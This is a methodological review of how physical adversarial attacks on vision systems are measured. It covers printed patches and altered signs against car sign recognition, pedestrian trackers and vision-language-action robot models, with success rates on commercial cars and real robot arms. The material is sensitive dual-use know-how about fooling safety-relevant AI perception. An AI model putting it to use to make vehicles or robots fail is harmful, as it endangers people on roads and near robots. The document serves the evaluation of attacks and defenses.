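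Tracking can even magnify an attack. The main result of the 2019 study was that a few frames with a displaced box can corrupt the tracker's estimate of an object's motion, and the error lasts after the detector has recovered. Two or three frames were enough on average. Ma and colleagues found that the earlier method never worked in their physical tests, but their own version, shown on a monitor, succeeded in 79 percent of tests with a real vehicle. A frame-level rate is almost useless for measuring this kind of attack, because the attack may need to affect only a handful of frames in a clip.

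The type of tracker matters as much as its thresholds. *AdvSerial* (2026), a study of printed clothing meant to hide pedestrians from roadside cameras, tested its attack and an older pattern, AdvReal, on four trackers.

| Tracker | Failure rate, no attack | AdvSerial | AdvReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteTrack | 8.5% | 89.5% | 61.5% |
| DeepSORT | 7.7% | 56.7% | 28.6% |
| QDTrack | 14.6% | 29.2% | 36.9% |
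| SiamRPN++ | 4.6% | 6.2% | 4.6% |

With DeepSORT, the longest gap in tracking grew from 10 frames to 74. SiamRPN++ hardly changed because it searches each new frame for an area that looks like the person it is following, without using the detector. The attacks' ranking also depends on the tracker, since AdvReal did better against QDTrack. *AdvSerial* concludes that sustained detection failures directly disrupt real surveillance systems. That may hold for systems built like ByteTrack, but the gain over the clean control was less than 15 percentage points for QDTrack and less than 2 for SiamRPN++.

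### Thirty combinations on four cars

Researchers can rarely tell which rule a commercial car uses, so the direct test is to drive the car past an altered sign and watch its display. In their study of commercial systems, Wang and colleagues tested four cars this way, all from model years 2023 and 2024 and labelled C1 to C4. To protect the manufacturers, they listed five possible models, one of them a decoy: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. C1 recognized only stop signs, C3 and C4 only speed limit signs, and C2 both, giving five pairs of car and sign type.

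The group rebuilt three published hiding attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE. It computed each one against two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, because the models inside the cars were unknown. It then tested the six resulting versions on five pairs of car and sign, with three runs for each of the 30 combinations.

The tests took place on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons, in 25,000 to 30,000 lux of light. Each run began about 50 meters from the sign, farther than the car could detect an unaltered one, and the car drove at 5 mph, the site's speed limit. The temporary signs would not be on any map, so the cars could not have displayed them from map data. An attack on a stop sign succeeded if the car failed to display the sign before passing it. The cars showed a new speed limit only when they were about halfway past the sign, so the group checked the display at that point.

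The cars displayed the clean signs in all 15 control runs. The table compares the attacks' results with the transfer rates in the original papers, which are success rates against models other than the one used to compute the pattern.

| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
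| All three | 51.6% (average) | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

The two successful combinations, RP2 computed against Faster R-CNN and SIB computed against YOLO v5, each hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs. Neither attack worked on C2's speed-limit recognition. FTE had the highest reported success rate, and its designers said it had fooled one commercial car of an unnamed model, but it failed on all four cars here.

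Three runs leave a wide margin of error for any single combination, but the overall result is clearly far below what the papers suggest. The two averages measure different things, though. The 51.6 percent comes mostly from counting frames on research models, while the 6.67 percent is the share of combinations in which a car failed to display the sign. An attack that hides a sign in half of all frames could fail in every run if the car needs to recognise the sign in only one frame.

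Wang and colleagues estimated that their results apply to at least 33.2 percent of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That share includes all sales by the five listed brands, although the group tested only one model from each of four of those brands. Other models from the same brand may use different cameras or software, so "at least" is too strong.

### A sign that stays in memory

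To find out why the attacks did so poorly, the group tested how long the cars kept a sign in memory. They parked each car, showed it a roadside sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove past the place where it had been. A stored stop sign would stay on the display until the car passed that spot, and a stored speed limit would appear after the car passed it.

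C2, C3 and C4 kept the sign in every run, even after 60 seconds, while C1 never did. Trackers typically keep a lost object for three seconds at most, so tracking can't explain the result. The group called the design spatial memorization because the car keeps the sign in memory until it passes a certain place, however long that takes. One second in view was enough to store a sign, but the experiment didn't establish the minimum.

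Many earlier studies divided the car's approach to the sign into distance ranges and called a hiding attack effective if it had a high success rate in most of them. But an attack that is weak in only one range still fails if the car stores the sign in that range.

### Deriving SysHA and SysAA

Outsiders can't see a commercial car's frame-by-frame output, and few laboratories can rent four cars. Wang and colleagues therefore derived two formulas that estimate the system-level result from frame-level rates measured on a public model. SysHA is the estimated system-level success rate for a hiding attack, and SysAA is the same estimate for an appearing attack.

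Let *d* be the distance over which the model can detect the clean sign, *v* the car's speed and *t* the shortest time in which the car can store a sign. The car travels a distance of *vt* in that time, so the approach consists of

*m* = *d* ÷ (*vt*)

segments, in each of which the car could store the sign. A hiding attack has to succeed in all of them. If the segments are independent, its chance of doing so is the product of its success rates in the individual segments.

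Testers usually measure success in distance bins that don't match these segments. If there are *n* bins of equal width, each contains *m*/*n* segments. The formula uses the success rate of a bin, *f*, for every segment in it, which means raising *f* to the power *m*/*n*:

SysHA = (*f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₙ)^(*m*/*n*)

An appearing attack fails only if it fails in every segment. Its chance of failing in a segment is 1 − *f*, so its chance of succeeding at least once is

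SysAA = 1 − [(1 − *f*₁) × (1 − *f*₂) × … × (1 − *f*ₙ)]^(*m*/*n*)

In their conference slides, Wang and colleagues give an example of an attack that never works in the first of two segments and always works in the second, so its average success rate is 50 percent. At the system level, a hiding attack with these rates never succeeds, while an appearing attack always does. If the success rate is instead 50 percent in each of five segments, SysHA is 3.1 percent and SysAA is 96.9 percent. The group also proved that SysAA is never lower than SysHA when the frame-level rates are equal, provided the sign is in view long enough for the car to store it at least once.

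### Why a slow car is harder to fool

The number of segments in the formulas depends on the car's speed, since a slower car has more chances to store the sign. The table assumes that the sign is visible for 30 meters and that the car needs one second to store it.

| Speed | Segments | Hiding attack, 90% success per segment | Appearing attack, 10% success per segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 2.2 | 79% | 21% |
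| 15 mph | 4.5 | 62% | 38% |
| 5 mph | 13.4 | 24% | 76% |

An attack needs a success rate of about 73 percent per segment at 30 mph, but 95 percent at 5 mph, to have an even chance of hiding the sign throughout the approach. The car tests took place at 5 mph for safety. If the formula is right, the low speed made hiding the sign considerably harder, and some hiding attacks that failed on the roof might succeed at normal driving speed. But blur would also increase with speed and could weaken the printed pattern.

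### Earlier attacks scored with the formulas

The group applied SysHA to outdoor measurements of the three attacks, each against the detector its designers had developed it for. The results cover distances up to 30 meters.

| Attack and detector | Average over distance bins | SysHA |
|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB, YOLO v3 | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 47.5% | 5.2% |

RP2 hid the sign in only 10 percent of frames between 5 and 10 meters, and that one low rate sharply reduces the whole product. SIB was also weakest in that range but still hid the sign in 56.6 percent of frames.

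A product has an advantage over an average because it isn't inflated by distant bins where the detector never finds even a clean sign. The success rate in those bins is 100 percent, and multiplying by 1 changes nothing. In an earlier comparison, adding such bins raised the average for RP2 from 56.8 to 71.2 percent, but it would not change SysHA. A clean sign also correctly gets a SysHA of zero, because YOLO v2 found it in every frame within 10 meters.

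The choice of *t* is harder to defend. The published figures are averages over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph and over 20 memory times from 0.05 seconds to 1 second, each with equal weight. Nobody knows which of these times applies to a given car, and the result depends heavily on it. Applying the formula to the published rates for a speed of 30 mph gives:

| Time needed to store the sign | RP2 | SIB |
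|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 15% | 70% |
| 0.5 seconds | 2% | 50% |
| 0.1 seconds | 0% | 3% |

RP2 does badly in every case, but SIB could be a serious threat or a negligible one. A figure such as 45.1 percent is more useful if testers also show how it changes with *t*.

The formulas can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. When Wang and colleagues measured SIB outdoors against YOLO v3, its hiding version had about three times the frame-level rate of its appearing version. At the system level, the estimates were 45.1 percent for the hiding version and 87.6 percent for the appearing version. On six models that the attack's designers had not used, the estimates were 12.4 and 64.2 percent. Another design was meant to make appearing attacks work over a wider range of distances. It increased RP2's average frame-level rate by 22 percentage points but raised SysAA only from 98.2 to 100 percent,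 because RP2 without this design already succeeded somewhere on almost every approach.

Later car tests of an appearing attack, reported in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, fit this pattern. Researchers drove two commercial cars past patterns designed to make the cars' software detect a 5 km/h speed limit or "Children Crossing" sign. The signs appeared on the displays in 97 percent of runs. Between runs, the researchers moved the car away and made sure its memory was clear, because a sign left over from one run would have counted as a success in the next. Memorization is only one possible reason for the high rate, since the attack method was newer than those in the hiding tests and the cars may have been different models.

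Neither formula covers misclassification attacks, where a car may read the same sign as 25 mph in one segment and 45 mph in another. Wang and colleagues point out that the result then depends on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one. If the first reading stands, the attack has to succeed when the car first detects the sign. If later readings replace it, the last reading before the car passes a speed-limit sign decides the result.

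### How well the argument holds

SysHA uses the share of frames with a miss as the chance that a whole segment passes without the car storing the sign, but the two can be very different. Suppose an attack has an independent 90 percent chance of hiding the sign in each frame of a one-second segment filmed at 30 frames a second. If a single detection is enough to store the sign, the chance that the car misses it in all 30 frames is about 4 percent. If the car needs a full second of unbroken detections, the attack will almost always prevent it from storing the sign. SysHA's 90 percent is correct only if all the frames in a segment have the same result.

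The segments of one approach, like the frames of one clip, aren't independent. Suppose an attack hides the sign throughout nine of ten runs and never in the tenth. Its success rate is 90 percent in every segment and at the system level, whatever the speed, but the formula would give a system-level rate of 24 percent at 5 mph. Because the formula multiplies correlated rates as if they were independent, it makes hiding attacks look weaker than they are.

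A simpler calculation avoids the assumption of independence. If one detection is enough to store the sign, an attack can't hide it for a whole approach more often than it hides it in the worst distance bin. The success rate over a whole approach is then at most 10 percent for RP2 and 56.6 percent for SIB. RP2's low score is convincing even without the formula, at least for cars that store a sign quickly. Testers can report this limit next to SysHA without further tests.

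The results from the cars also don't look like a series of independent chances. In each of the 30 combinations, all three runs had the same result, whereas moderate chances of success would have produced some mixed results. To have even a 50 percent chance of succeeding in all three runs at 5 mph, an attack would need a success rate of about 98 percent per segment, assuming the same 30 meters and one-second segments as before. RP2 evidently hid the stop sign from C2 almost without interruption, although its transfer rate in the original paper was 18.9 percent. Whether a pattern works on a car seems to depend much more on the model inside the car than on luck during the approach.

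The results for C1 are the clearest evidence that memorization can't be the whole explanation. C1 kept no signs in memory, which should have made it easier to fool, yet all six attacks on it failed in all three runs. The most likely reason is that patterns computed against YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN didn't work on C1's detector. C2, the only car that any attack fooled, did keep signs in memory. This doesn't show that memorization makes a car easier to fool, because 24 of the 30 combinations involved cars with such a memory. If the two successes had fallen at random, both would have been among those 24 about 63 percent of the time.

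Wang and colleagues describe memorization only as one potential major factor. As evidence, they note that SysHA reduces the average transfer rate on six public models from 39.1 to 12.6 percent, which is closer to the 6.67 percent they measured on the cars. However, they calculated the 12.6 percent for speeds of 25 to 35 mph, and the cars were tested at 5 mph. The formula would give a lower figure at that speed, so the two numbers are close partly by coincidence.

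The group's memory experiment suggests a way to tell the two explanations apart on cars that store signs. Testers could show a parked car the altered sign for one second from one distance, cover it, and then drive past. If the display shows the sign, the car detected it from that distance despite the attack. Testers could repeat this at several distances to see where the pattern fails. If it fails at all of them, that would point to the detector. If it fails only over a short stretch of the approach, the car detected the sign briefly and its memory made the whole attack fail.

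## Testing whether the vehicle or robot does the wrong thing

Testers need a closed-loop test to find out whether an attack changes what the vehicle does. In this kind of test, the system's outputs control the vehicle and so change what the camera records next. Checking whether the system detects a stop sign is not enough, because the sign can appear on a car's display too late for the car to stop, and a car can miss a sign for most of an approach and still stop in time.

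### From the detector to the brakes

In a typical driving system, a planner uses the tracker's output to choose a path and a speed, and a controller turns them into steering and braking commands. The car moves, and the camera takes its next picture from the new position. A recorded video can't reproduce this loop because the detector's output doesn't affect the filmed car's speed. When the output does control the car, starting to slow down for a sign gives the car more chances to detect it again.

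The test also needs a model of the vehicle, above all of its brakes. A car that travels at speed *v* and brakes with a constant deceleration *a* needs a distance of *v*² ÷ 2*a* to stop, plus the distance it covers before the brakes respond. Without that delay, the distances are:

| Speed | Hard braking (6.0 m/s²) | Gentle braking (3.4 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 10 m | 18 m |
| 30 mph | 15 m | 26 m |
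| 35 mph | 20 m | 36 m |

If the car is already inside its braking distance when it first recognizes the stop sign, it will pass the stop line even if the detector works perfectly from then on. Misses farther away do no harm if the car recognizes the sign before it has to brake. The frames just before the braking point therefore matter most, and at higher speeds the car captures them farther from the sign.

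### Defining the violation first

Testers should write down what counts as a violation before the first run, because many runs end ambiguously. A car may stop half a meter past the line, or brake hard and stop just short of it. *RACF* (2026), a study of a defense for small autonomous cars, has a clear rule for what counts as a violation.

In *RACF*, a trial succeeds only if the car brakes and its stopping distance meets a preset threshold, so late braking counts as a failure. Testers can also log the car's speed at the stop line, since crossing it at 2 mph is less dangerous than at 35 mph.

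The test for wrong behavior depends on the attack. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) put adversarial patches on simulated pedestrians' T-shirts and checked whether the car changed its motion and came to a complete stop. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) used the standard measures of the CARLA Leaderboard, a public test for simulated driving, which include lane infractions and route completion.

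The clean control runs need to be scored by the same rule as the attacked runs, because driving software also makes mistakes without an attack. In *Off the Rails* (2026), a test of four models that plan a car's path, two models had a collision rate of 16.7 percent without a patch and 33.3 percent with one, so only half of the second figure is attack gain. The reported collision rates for this test are all multiples of one twelfth, so the increase may be as few as two extra collisions. A random texture had an attack success rate of 100 percent on one model but changed no model's collision rate, and the researchers called that score spurious.

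### A simulated car with a real detector's errors

Wang and colleagues (2023) used the detection rates from their footage of clean and altered stop signs to control what a simulated car detected at each distance. They drove the car through a model of San Francisco in the driving simulator SVL. Each time the simulator reported the stop sign, their software randomly kept or deleted the detection, based on the rate for that distance. If an attack had hidden the sign in 60 percent of the frames filmed at that distance, the software deleted each detection with a probability of 60 percent.

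The remaining detections went to a common type of tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving software, and standard controllers for speed and steering. With this design, the researchers didn't have to rely on a simulator's rendering of a printed patch. But the detections they kept gave the sign's exact position, whereas a real detector's boxes shift from frame to frame, which makes tracking harder.

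The car drove at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs at each speed from different starting positions. A run counted as a violation if the car went past the stop line. The group tested five combinations of attack and detector. Frame-level success rates were as high as 71.2 percent, but the group recorded no violations.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to braking distance. The car needed about 15 meters to stop from 30 mph and 20 meters from 35 mph, which corresponds to hard braking. The attacks worked best at longer distances, so the tracker had always picked up the sign before the car reached the point where it had to brake.

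The study's results for clean signs, its control condition, appear inconsistent. One table lists no violations at any speed. A later table omits YOLO v2 at 30 and 35 mph and YOLO v3 at 35 mph, and the researchers write that they included only cases in which the car never ran a clean sign. The detection rates support the later table, because YOLO v2 never detected the clean sign beyond 20 meters. A car that needs 20 meters to stop would probably have passed the line even without an attack.

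The table below therefore uses the highest speed at which each detector should have a valid clean control. The last two columns give the detection rates in the five-meter range just before the car has to brake.

| Attack and detector | Frame-level success, 4–45 m | Speed | Range | Clean sign detected | Altered sign detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v2 | 71.2% | 25 mph | 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
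| FTE, YOLO v3 | 53.3% | 30 mph | 15–20 m | 100% | 87.3% |
| SIB, YOLO v3 | 53.1% | 30 mph | 15–20 m | 100% | 90.4% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 41.0% | 35 mph | 20–25 m | 98.7% | 88.2% |
| SIB, Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 35 mph | 20–25 m | 100% | 100% |

RP2 has the highest frame-level rate but caused no violations, which is unsurprising because it had no apparent effect in the range that determines whether the car stops.

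### How far the result extends

Despite the zeros, a patch can still make a car run a stop sign. When Wang and colleagues used the evaluation setting to guide the design of new versions of RP2 and FTE, the average violation rate across six combinations of attack, detector and speed rose by around 70 percentage points. The rates for individual combinations ranged from 10 to 100 percent. Frame-level success rates over the full approach rose by only 17 to 21 points, but a modest change in that average can hide a large change near the braking point.

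The zero violation rates also depend on how the car is set up. In another test at 35 mph, the group tried three tracker settings, each with hard and gentle braking. The original FTE attack on YOLO v5 caused violations in an average of about 18 percent of runs, and all of these violations occurred with gentle braking. The group reported no runs with a clean sign for this test. A gently braking car needs about 36 meters to stop, and between 35 and 40 meters YOLO v5 detected even the clean sign in only 25.3 percent of frames, so the car might have failed to stop at some clean signs too.

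An earlier attack on pedestrian detection, using a printed T-shirt, was even more successful. In the simulator, the car hit the pedestrian in about 47 percent of runs, averaged over three detectors and three speeds. The study's conclusion that earlier attacks "cannot achieve any system-level effects" is therefore too broad even for its own experiments, although it fits the stop-sign tests with the original car settings.

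### Misses in a row

Deleting detections at random is the weakest part of the method, because a detection rate for a whole distance range doesn't show how the misses were grouped.

Suppose a tracker drops a sign after 20 misses in a row. If the software deletes each detection independently with a probability of 60 percent, the chance of deleting a given run of 20 is 0.6²⁰, or about 0.004 percent. If the misses are fully correlated, so that the detector misses either all 20 frames or none, the chance is 60 percent, even though the frame-level rate is the same.

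Real misses can come in long blocks of consecutive frames. Cao and colleagues filmed a pedestrian with a printed patch from inside a car, and the detector missed the person continuously for more than two seconds, from four meters away until contact. At 30 frames a second, that is over 60 frames. Even if each frame had an independent 90 percent chance of a miss, 60 misses in a row would happen only about 0.2 percent of the time. The clip is good evidence that misses cluster, but weak evidence about traffic at normal speed, because a car that takes two seconds to cover four meters is moving at less than 5 mph.

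Random deletion can also make an attack look stronger than it is. A tracker needs several detections before it starts to follow a sign, and scattered misses are more likely to interrupt them than misses in one block. If a detector finds the sign in 40 percent of frames, the chance that it finds the sign in four given consecutive frames is 2.6 percent when misses are independent and 40 percent when they are fully correlated. Researchers therefore have to look at the order of the misses to tell which way assuming independent misses biases a result.

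For several of the stop-sign tests, the order of detected and missed frames hardly matters. Faster R-CNN found SIB's sign in every frame up to 40 meters, and at 30 mph YOLO v5 found FTE's sign in 99.7 percent of frames just before the braking point. The detector missed RP2's sign no more often than a clean sign there. The other cases are less certain. In three rows of the table, the detector missed the altered sign in 10 to 13 percent of frames. If all these misses fell in the same few approaches, the car might run the sign about one time in ten, and ten runs without a violation would not rule that out.

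The main finding still holds, because an attack can have a high frame-level success rate and still be weak where the car has to brake. The exact violation rates, including those of the redesigned attacks, are less certain. A better simulation would replay the detector's outputs from a continuous drive in their original order. Testers who have only detection rates can run the simulation twice, once with independent deletions and once with a single random draw for each distance range, to see how much assuming independence changes the results.

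### PASS, a shared test platform

Closed-loop tests take a lot of engineering, and few attack studies have included them. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2022) surveyed 23 papers on attacks against camera-based detection in driving and found that 20 tested only the component under attack. They built PASS, a prototype platform on which researchers could test different attacks and defenses under the same conditions.

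PASS has five parts. The first is the driving software, either as separate modules that researchers can replace or as a complete system such as Apollo or OpenPilot. The second is the SVL simulator, which simulates the vehicle and its surroundings. A software bridge carries sensor data from the simulator to the driving software and sends driving commands back. Plugins let researchers add an attack, for example by placing a patch in the simulated scene. The fifth part is a library of measures that calculates collision rates, traffic violations and delays alongside frame-level success rates.

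The group used the prototype for two security contests, with more than 100 teams in all. In one challenge, teams designed a patch for the side of a truck to make a simulated car crash into it. One patch hid the truck from the detector in over 60 percent of frames but failed because the tracker bridged the missed detections. Only a few patches caused collisions. The result supports the main finding of Wang and colleagues without relying on random deletions, because the misses occurred in the order the car's approach produced them. However, it is a single example, and the patch was rendered, not printed.

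Hu and colleagues argue that system-level results are comparable only if researchers use the same scenario and calculate the measure the same way, because braking distances differ so much between highways and local roads. Their prototype had 45 stop-sign scenarios and almost 1,000 for traffic lights. It did not include commercial cars' software, which they hoped to add with help from other researchers.

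### When a run is a robot task

Closed-loop tests are easier with robots in one respect, because a run has an obvious end. A vision-language-action model takes camera pictures and a written instruction, such as "put the bottle into the pot", and outputs movements for a robot arm. Each run is one attempt at the task, and an untargeted attack succeeds if the robot fails.

*When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested a patch in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four groups of ten tasks, with ten runs per task, or 400 per condition. The researchers computed the patch, which covered about 5 percent of the picture, on the model OpenVLA and then tested it on other models. It reduced the task success rate of one OpenVLA variant from 98.25 to 5.75 percent. For variants trained separately on each task group, the rate fell from 97 to 43.5 percent. For π0, which has a different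 design, it fell only from 92 to 86 percent.

The study also reports results for a "physical" setting, in which the first variant's success rate fell to 40.25 percent. These runs also took place in the simulator, not on a real robot. "Physical" here means that the researchers computed the patch on a model trained with real-world recordings.

Their test on a physical robot was much smaller. They tried three tasks three times each, and the robot failed in all nine runs with the patch. They published pictures of successful runs without the patch but didn't report how often the robot succeeded without it. Nine failures in nine independent runs would be very unlikely if the robot normally failed a third of the time, but if it usually failed at these tasks, they would be little evidence that the patch had any effect.

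### The robot's ordinary failures

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) shows how much a missing control can matter. It defines attack success rate as the share of all runs in which the robot failed. OpenVLA failed in 23.5 percent of runs with no patch and in 39.5 percent with an ordinary picture as the patch. One older attack scored 42.3 percent, less than three points above the ordinary picture, though it would look moderately effective without that comparison. The study's own attack reached 86 percent under the same conditions, so most of its effect came from the pattern.

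The failure rate with an unoptimized patch varies between studies, so testers can't reuse another paper's figure as their control. Three studies of OpenVLA on LIBERO found nearly the same failure rate without a patch, 23 to 24 percent. With an unoptimized patch, the model failed in 28.3 percent of runs in the study by Lu, Yu and colleagues, 39.5 percent in *Hidden in Plain Sight* and an average of 49.5 percent in *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026). Placement probably explains some of the difference. Lu's group chose positions that did not cover objects in the scene, while Zhang's group placed patches at random within the picture.

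The effect of a random patch also differs between robot models. *One Patch, Many Policies* (November 2026) compared five models, with 400 simulated runs per condition. The researchers put a 25-centimeter-wide patch beside or beneath an object that the robot had to handle.

| Model | Failures, no patch | Failures, random patch | Failures, adversarial patch | Increase due to the pattern, in points |
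|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 4.5% | 37.75% | 67.5% | 29.75 |
| LaWAM | 1.0% | 7.75% | 63.25% | 55.5 |
| Cosmos Policy | 1.5% | 14.0% | 61.25% | 47.25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 3.75% | 12.5% | 50.0% | 37.5 |
| π0 | 7.0% | 23.75% | 74.0% | 50.25 |

The researchers computed the pattern on FastWAM, but the pattern itself added fewer failures on FastWAM than on any other model. More than half of the increase in FastWAM's failures came from having any patch in the scene. Without the random patch for comparison, FastWAM would have looked about as vulnerable to the pattern as LaWAM.

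A robot can also fail a task but complete part of it correctly. In another test, the researchers moved the patch under the second of two objects, and the robot still handled the first object correctly in 90 percent of the failed runs. Recording the step at which a task fails shows whether the patch disrupts the robot generally or only near one object.

### Tests on real robot arms

Two studies from 2026 report success rates on physical robots with and without a printed patch. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) reports 50 runs of each of two tasks under each condition. Zhang and colleagues ran 100 trials of each of three tasks, randomizing the order of the trials and varying the objects' starting positions and the camera's viewpoint.

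| Study and task | Success, no patch | Success, adversarial patch | Attack gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Partially Observable*, bottle into pot | 72% | 12% | 60 |
| *Partially Observable*, toy between bowls | 58% | 8% | 50 |
| Zhang, pick and place | 79% | 32% | 47 |
| Zhang, open drawer | 71% | 23% | 48 |
| Zhang, stack | 66% | 14% | 52 |

The robots failed in 21 to 42 percent of runs without a patch. In the first study, the failure rate under attack was higher for the toy (92 percent) than for the bottle (88 percent), but the attack gain was lower for the toy. With 50 independent trials per condition, each gain has a margin of error of about 15 points, so the attack clearly had an effect, but the ranking of the tasks is uncertain.

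Neither study reports a success rate for a random patch on the real arm. In Zhang and colleagues' simulator tests, a random patch raised OpenVLA's average failure rate by about 26 points. If it had a similar effect on their real robot, it would account for about half of the 49-point average increase.

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, the researchers tested a real robot arm by putting a printed patch into the camera's view during a task. The arm stopped, resumed when they removed the patch, and stopped again when they put it back. This makes an unrelated malfunction unlikely, but repeating the sequence with a blank sheet would show whether the pattern was necessary. The study gives no failure rates for the real robot.

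Some attacks slow a robot down without making it fail. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* therefore adds a score that also counts delay. A failed run scores 1. A completed run scores

max(0, *T*ₐ − *T*₀) ÷ (*T*ₘ + 1 − *T*₀)

where *T*ₐ is the number of steps the robot took with the patch, *T*₀ the number without it and *T*ₘ the maximum allowed. If a task normally takes 100 steps, takes 200 with the patch and has a limit of 300, the run scores about 0.5. In one set of simulated tests, the average failure rate was 58.7 percent but the average score was 80.1 percent, so delays contributed more than 21 points.

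The formula counts slower runs but not faster ones. If a robot's completion time varies by chance, even a patch with no effect will get a positive score. Running the clean condition twice and scoring one set of runs against the other would show how large that score is.

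## Replacing the road with pictures, simulators or reconstructed scenes

Filming dozens of patches in every light and at every distance takes more time than most groups have, and some tests would be dangerous on a public road. Researchers therefore often replace part of the physical test with stored photographs or computer-generated images. The five common substitutes differ in how much of the image comes from a camera.

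| Substitute | Real | Computed | Testers can vary | Usually missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-plane overlay | Background photograph | Patch, sometimes the object | Patch, size, position, brightness | All effects of printing and filming on the patch |
| Photographed printed patches | Whole picture | Nothing | Only the model or defense | Motion blur, video compression |
| Street photographs with fitted patches | Scene and sign | Patch | Patch design, size and place on the sign | Print color, glare, bending; blur and compression of the patch |
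| Game-engine simulator | Nothing | Whole picture | Nearly everything, including weather and camera path | Print color, bending; often lens faults, exposure errors and compression |
| Scene rebuilt from photographs | Layout and appearance of one place | New views and the patch | Camera position, distance, zoom | Print color, bending, glare on the patch, motion blur, passing obstructions |

### Pasting a patch onto a picture

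For an image-plane overlay, software scales, rotates and warps the patch, perhaps adjusts its brightness, and pastes it onto a picture. Testers can score one patch on thousands of pictures this way. Each picture has an exact clean counterpart, so they can calculate the conditional success rate without the problems of pairing attacked and clean frames from filmed drives.

A digitally overlaid patch has not passed through the camera's lens and sensor as the background has, so unless the testers degrade it, it keeps its full color and sharpness however dark or blurred the background is. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, objected that digital tests often put an upright square patch anywhere in the picture and ignored the lighting and the object's pose. Yuan and Zhang add that an overlaid patch can still look front-facing at angles from which a real one would appear narrow or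 partly hidden.

Pasting a patch into a picture also makes it easy to show the patch too large. With a camera that records 1,920 by 1,080 pixels across a 65-degree view, a ten-inch square patch fills 5 percent of the picture only when it is about 1.2 meters away. At ten meters it is about 38 pixels wide and fills less than a tenth of one percent. In the overlay test for *APRICOT*, the patches filled 5 to 25 percent of each picture, but in the photographs of printed patches they generally filled about 2 percent. The lower success rates in the photographs therefore can't be attributed to printing alone.

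### Collections of photographed patches

*APRICOT* contains 1,011 photographs of 60 printed patches, which 20 volunteers took with their phones in the summer of 2019. Each patch was computed to make one of three detectors report a particular object, such as an apple, a cat or a person, and was printed ten inches across on matte card. Each volunteer took three patches to at least five public places and varied the distance, angle and composition. The print colors, light and lens effects are all real, and in about a quarter of the pictures the card isn't flat.

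The patches fooled Faster R-CNN in 38 percent of the photographs, RetinaNet in 31 percent and SSD in 17 percent when any false box on the patch counted as a success. When the box also had to carry the label the attacker had chosen, the rates were 11, 4 and 2 percent. Each detector's rates include patches designed for the other two.

The collection has no photographs of the same scenes with a blank or randomly patterned card, so the untargeted rates may include some errors that a brightly colored card without an adversarial pattern would also have caused. The detectors' false labels depended on the shape of the card. They often labeled round patches as kites or umbrellas, and square ones as televisions, handbags or books.

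Comparisons within the collection also need care. The 20 volunteers had three patches each, 60 in total, so it appears that only one person photographed each patch. A difference between two patches may therefore partly reflect who took the pictures. The study reports that patches at severe angles caused the most untargeted errors "by a large margin", but that group contains only 15 photographs.

Researchers can't add a new patch to these photographs, so testing a newer detector on them only shows how well patches made for three older detectors transfer to it. Poor transfer doesn't mean the newer detector would resist a patch designed for it. The collection is more useful for testing defenses, because researchers can check whether a defense recognizes real printed patches in ordinary surroundings without printing any themselves.

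### Fitting a patch to a photographed sign

Hingun and colleagues used photographs of real streets and signs, and added only the patch by computer. They took the photographs from Mapillary Vistas, a collection of 20,000 street scenes from around the world, and prepared 14,651 signs in 8,433 of them.

The collection marks which pixels belong to each sign. The group's software uses these pixels to trace the sign's outline, fills in any dents and fits an ellipse or a polygon. It then picks four reference points, such as the corners of a square sign, and calculates the change of perspective that maps the same points on a flat drawing of the sign to their places in the photograph. Applying this change to the patch gives it the sign's slant and size. A triangle has only three corners, so for triangular signs the software uses a simpler transformation that cannot make one side look farther away.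 The group checked every fit by eye and corrected the errors.

To match the lighting, the software sorts the brightness values of all the sign's pixels. It takes the 20th percentile as β and the difference between the 20th and 80th percentiles as α. Each value *P* in the patch then becomes

α*P* + β

Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, and the 20th and 80th percentiles of a shaded sign's brightness are 0.1 and 0.5. White in the patch then becomes 0.5 and black becomes 0.1, so the patch is darker and has less contrast. The formula uses the same two numbers for the whole patch, so it can't reproduce glare on one corner or the shadow of a branch.

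The group checked how realistic the method was with 11 real signs. They photographed each sign with and without a patch in four scenes, rendered the patch onto the clean photographs, and compared the results with the photographs of the real patch. The average error in the position of the patch's corners was about a third smaller with the full perspective change than with shifting and scaling alone. The average color error was 0.11, or about 11 percent of the full range if values run from 0 to 1.

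This is a useful check, but the group chose the 20th percentile because it gave the lowest error on the same 44 pairs of photographs. They also compared corners and colors instead of detector outputs. The test therefore shows that a rendered patch looks roughly right, but not that it fools a detector as often as a printed one.

### How strong the fitted patches were

For the main test, Hingun and colleagues computed one patch for each of 100 kinds of sign, using five photographs of that kind and full access to the detector. The table shows the share of signs that each detector missed or labeled wrongly.

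| Detector | No patch | One 10 × 10 inch patch | One 10 × 20 inch patch | Two 10 × 20 inch patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 4.3% | 15.4% | 22.4% | 50.0% |
| YOLOF | 18.5% | 33.7% | 42.7% | 72.8% |
| DINO | 14.1% | 32.0% | 35.4% | 62.8% |

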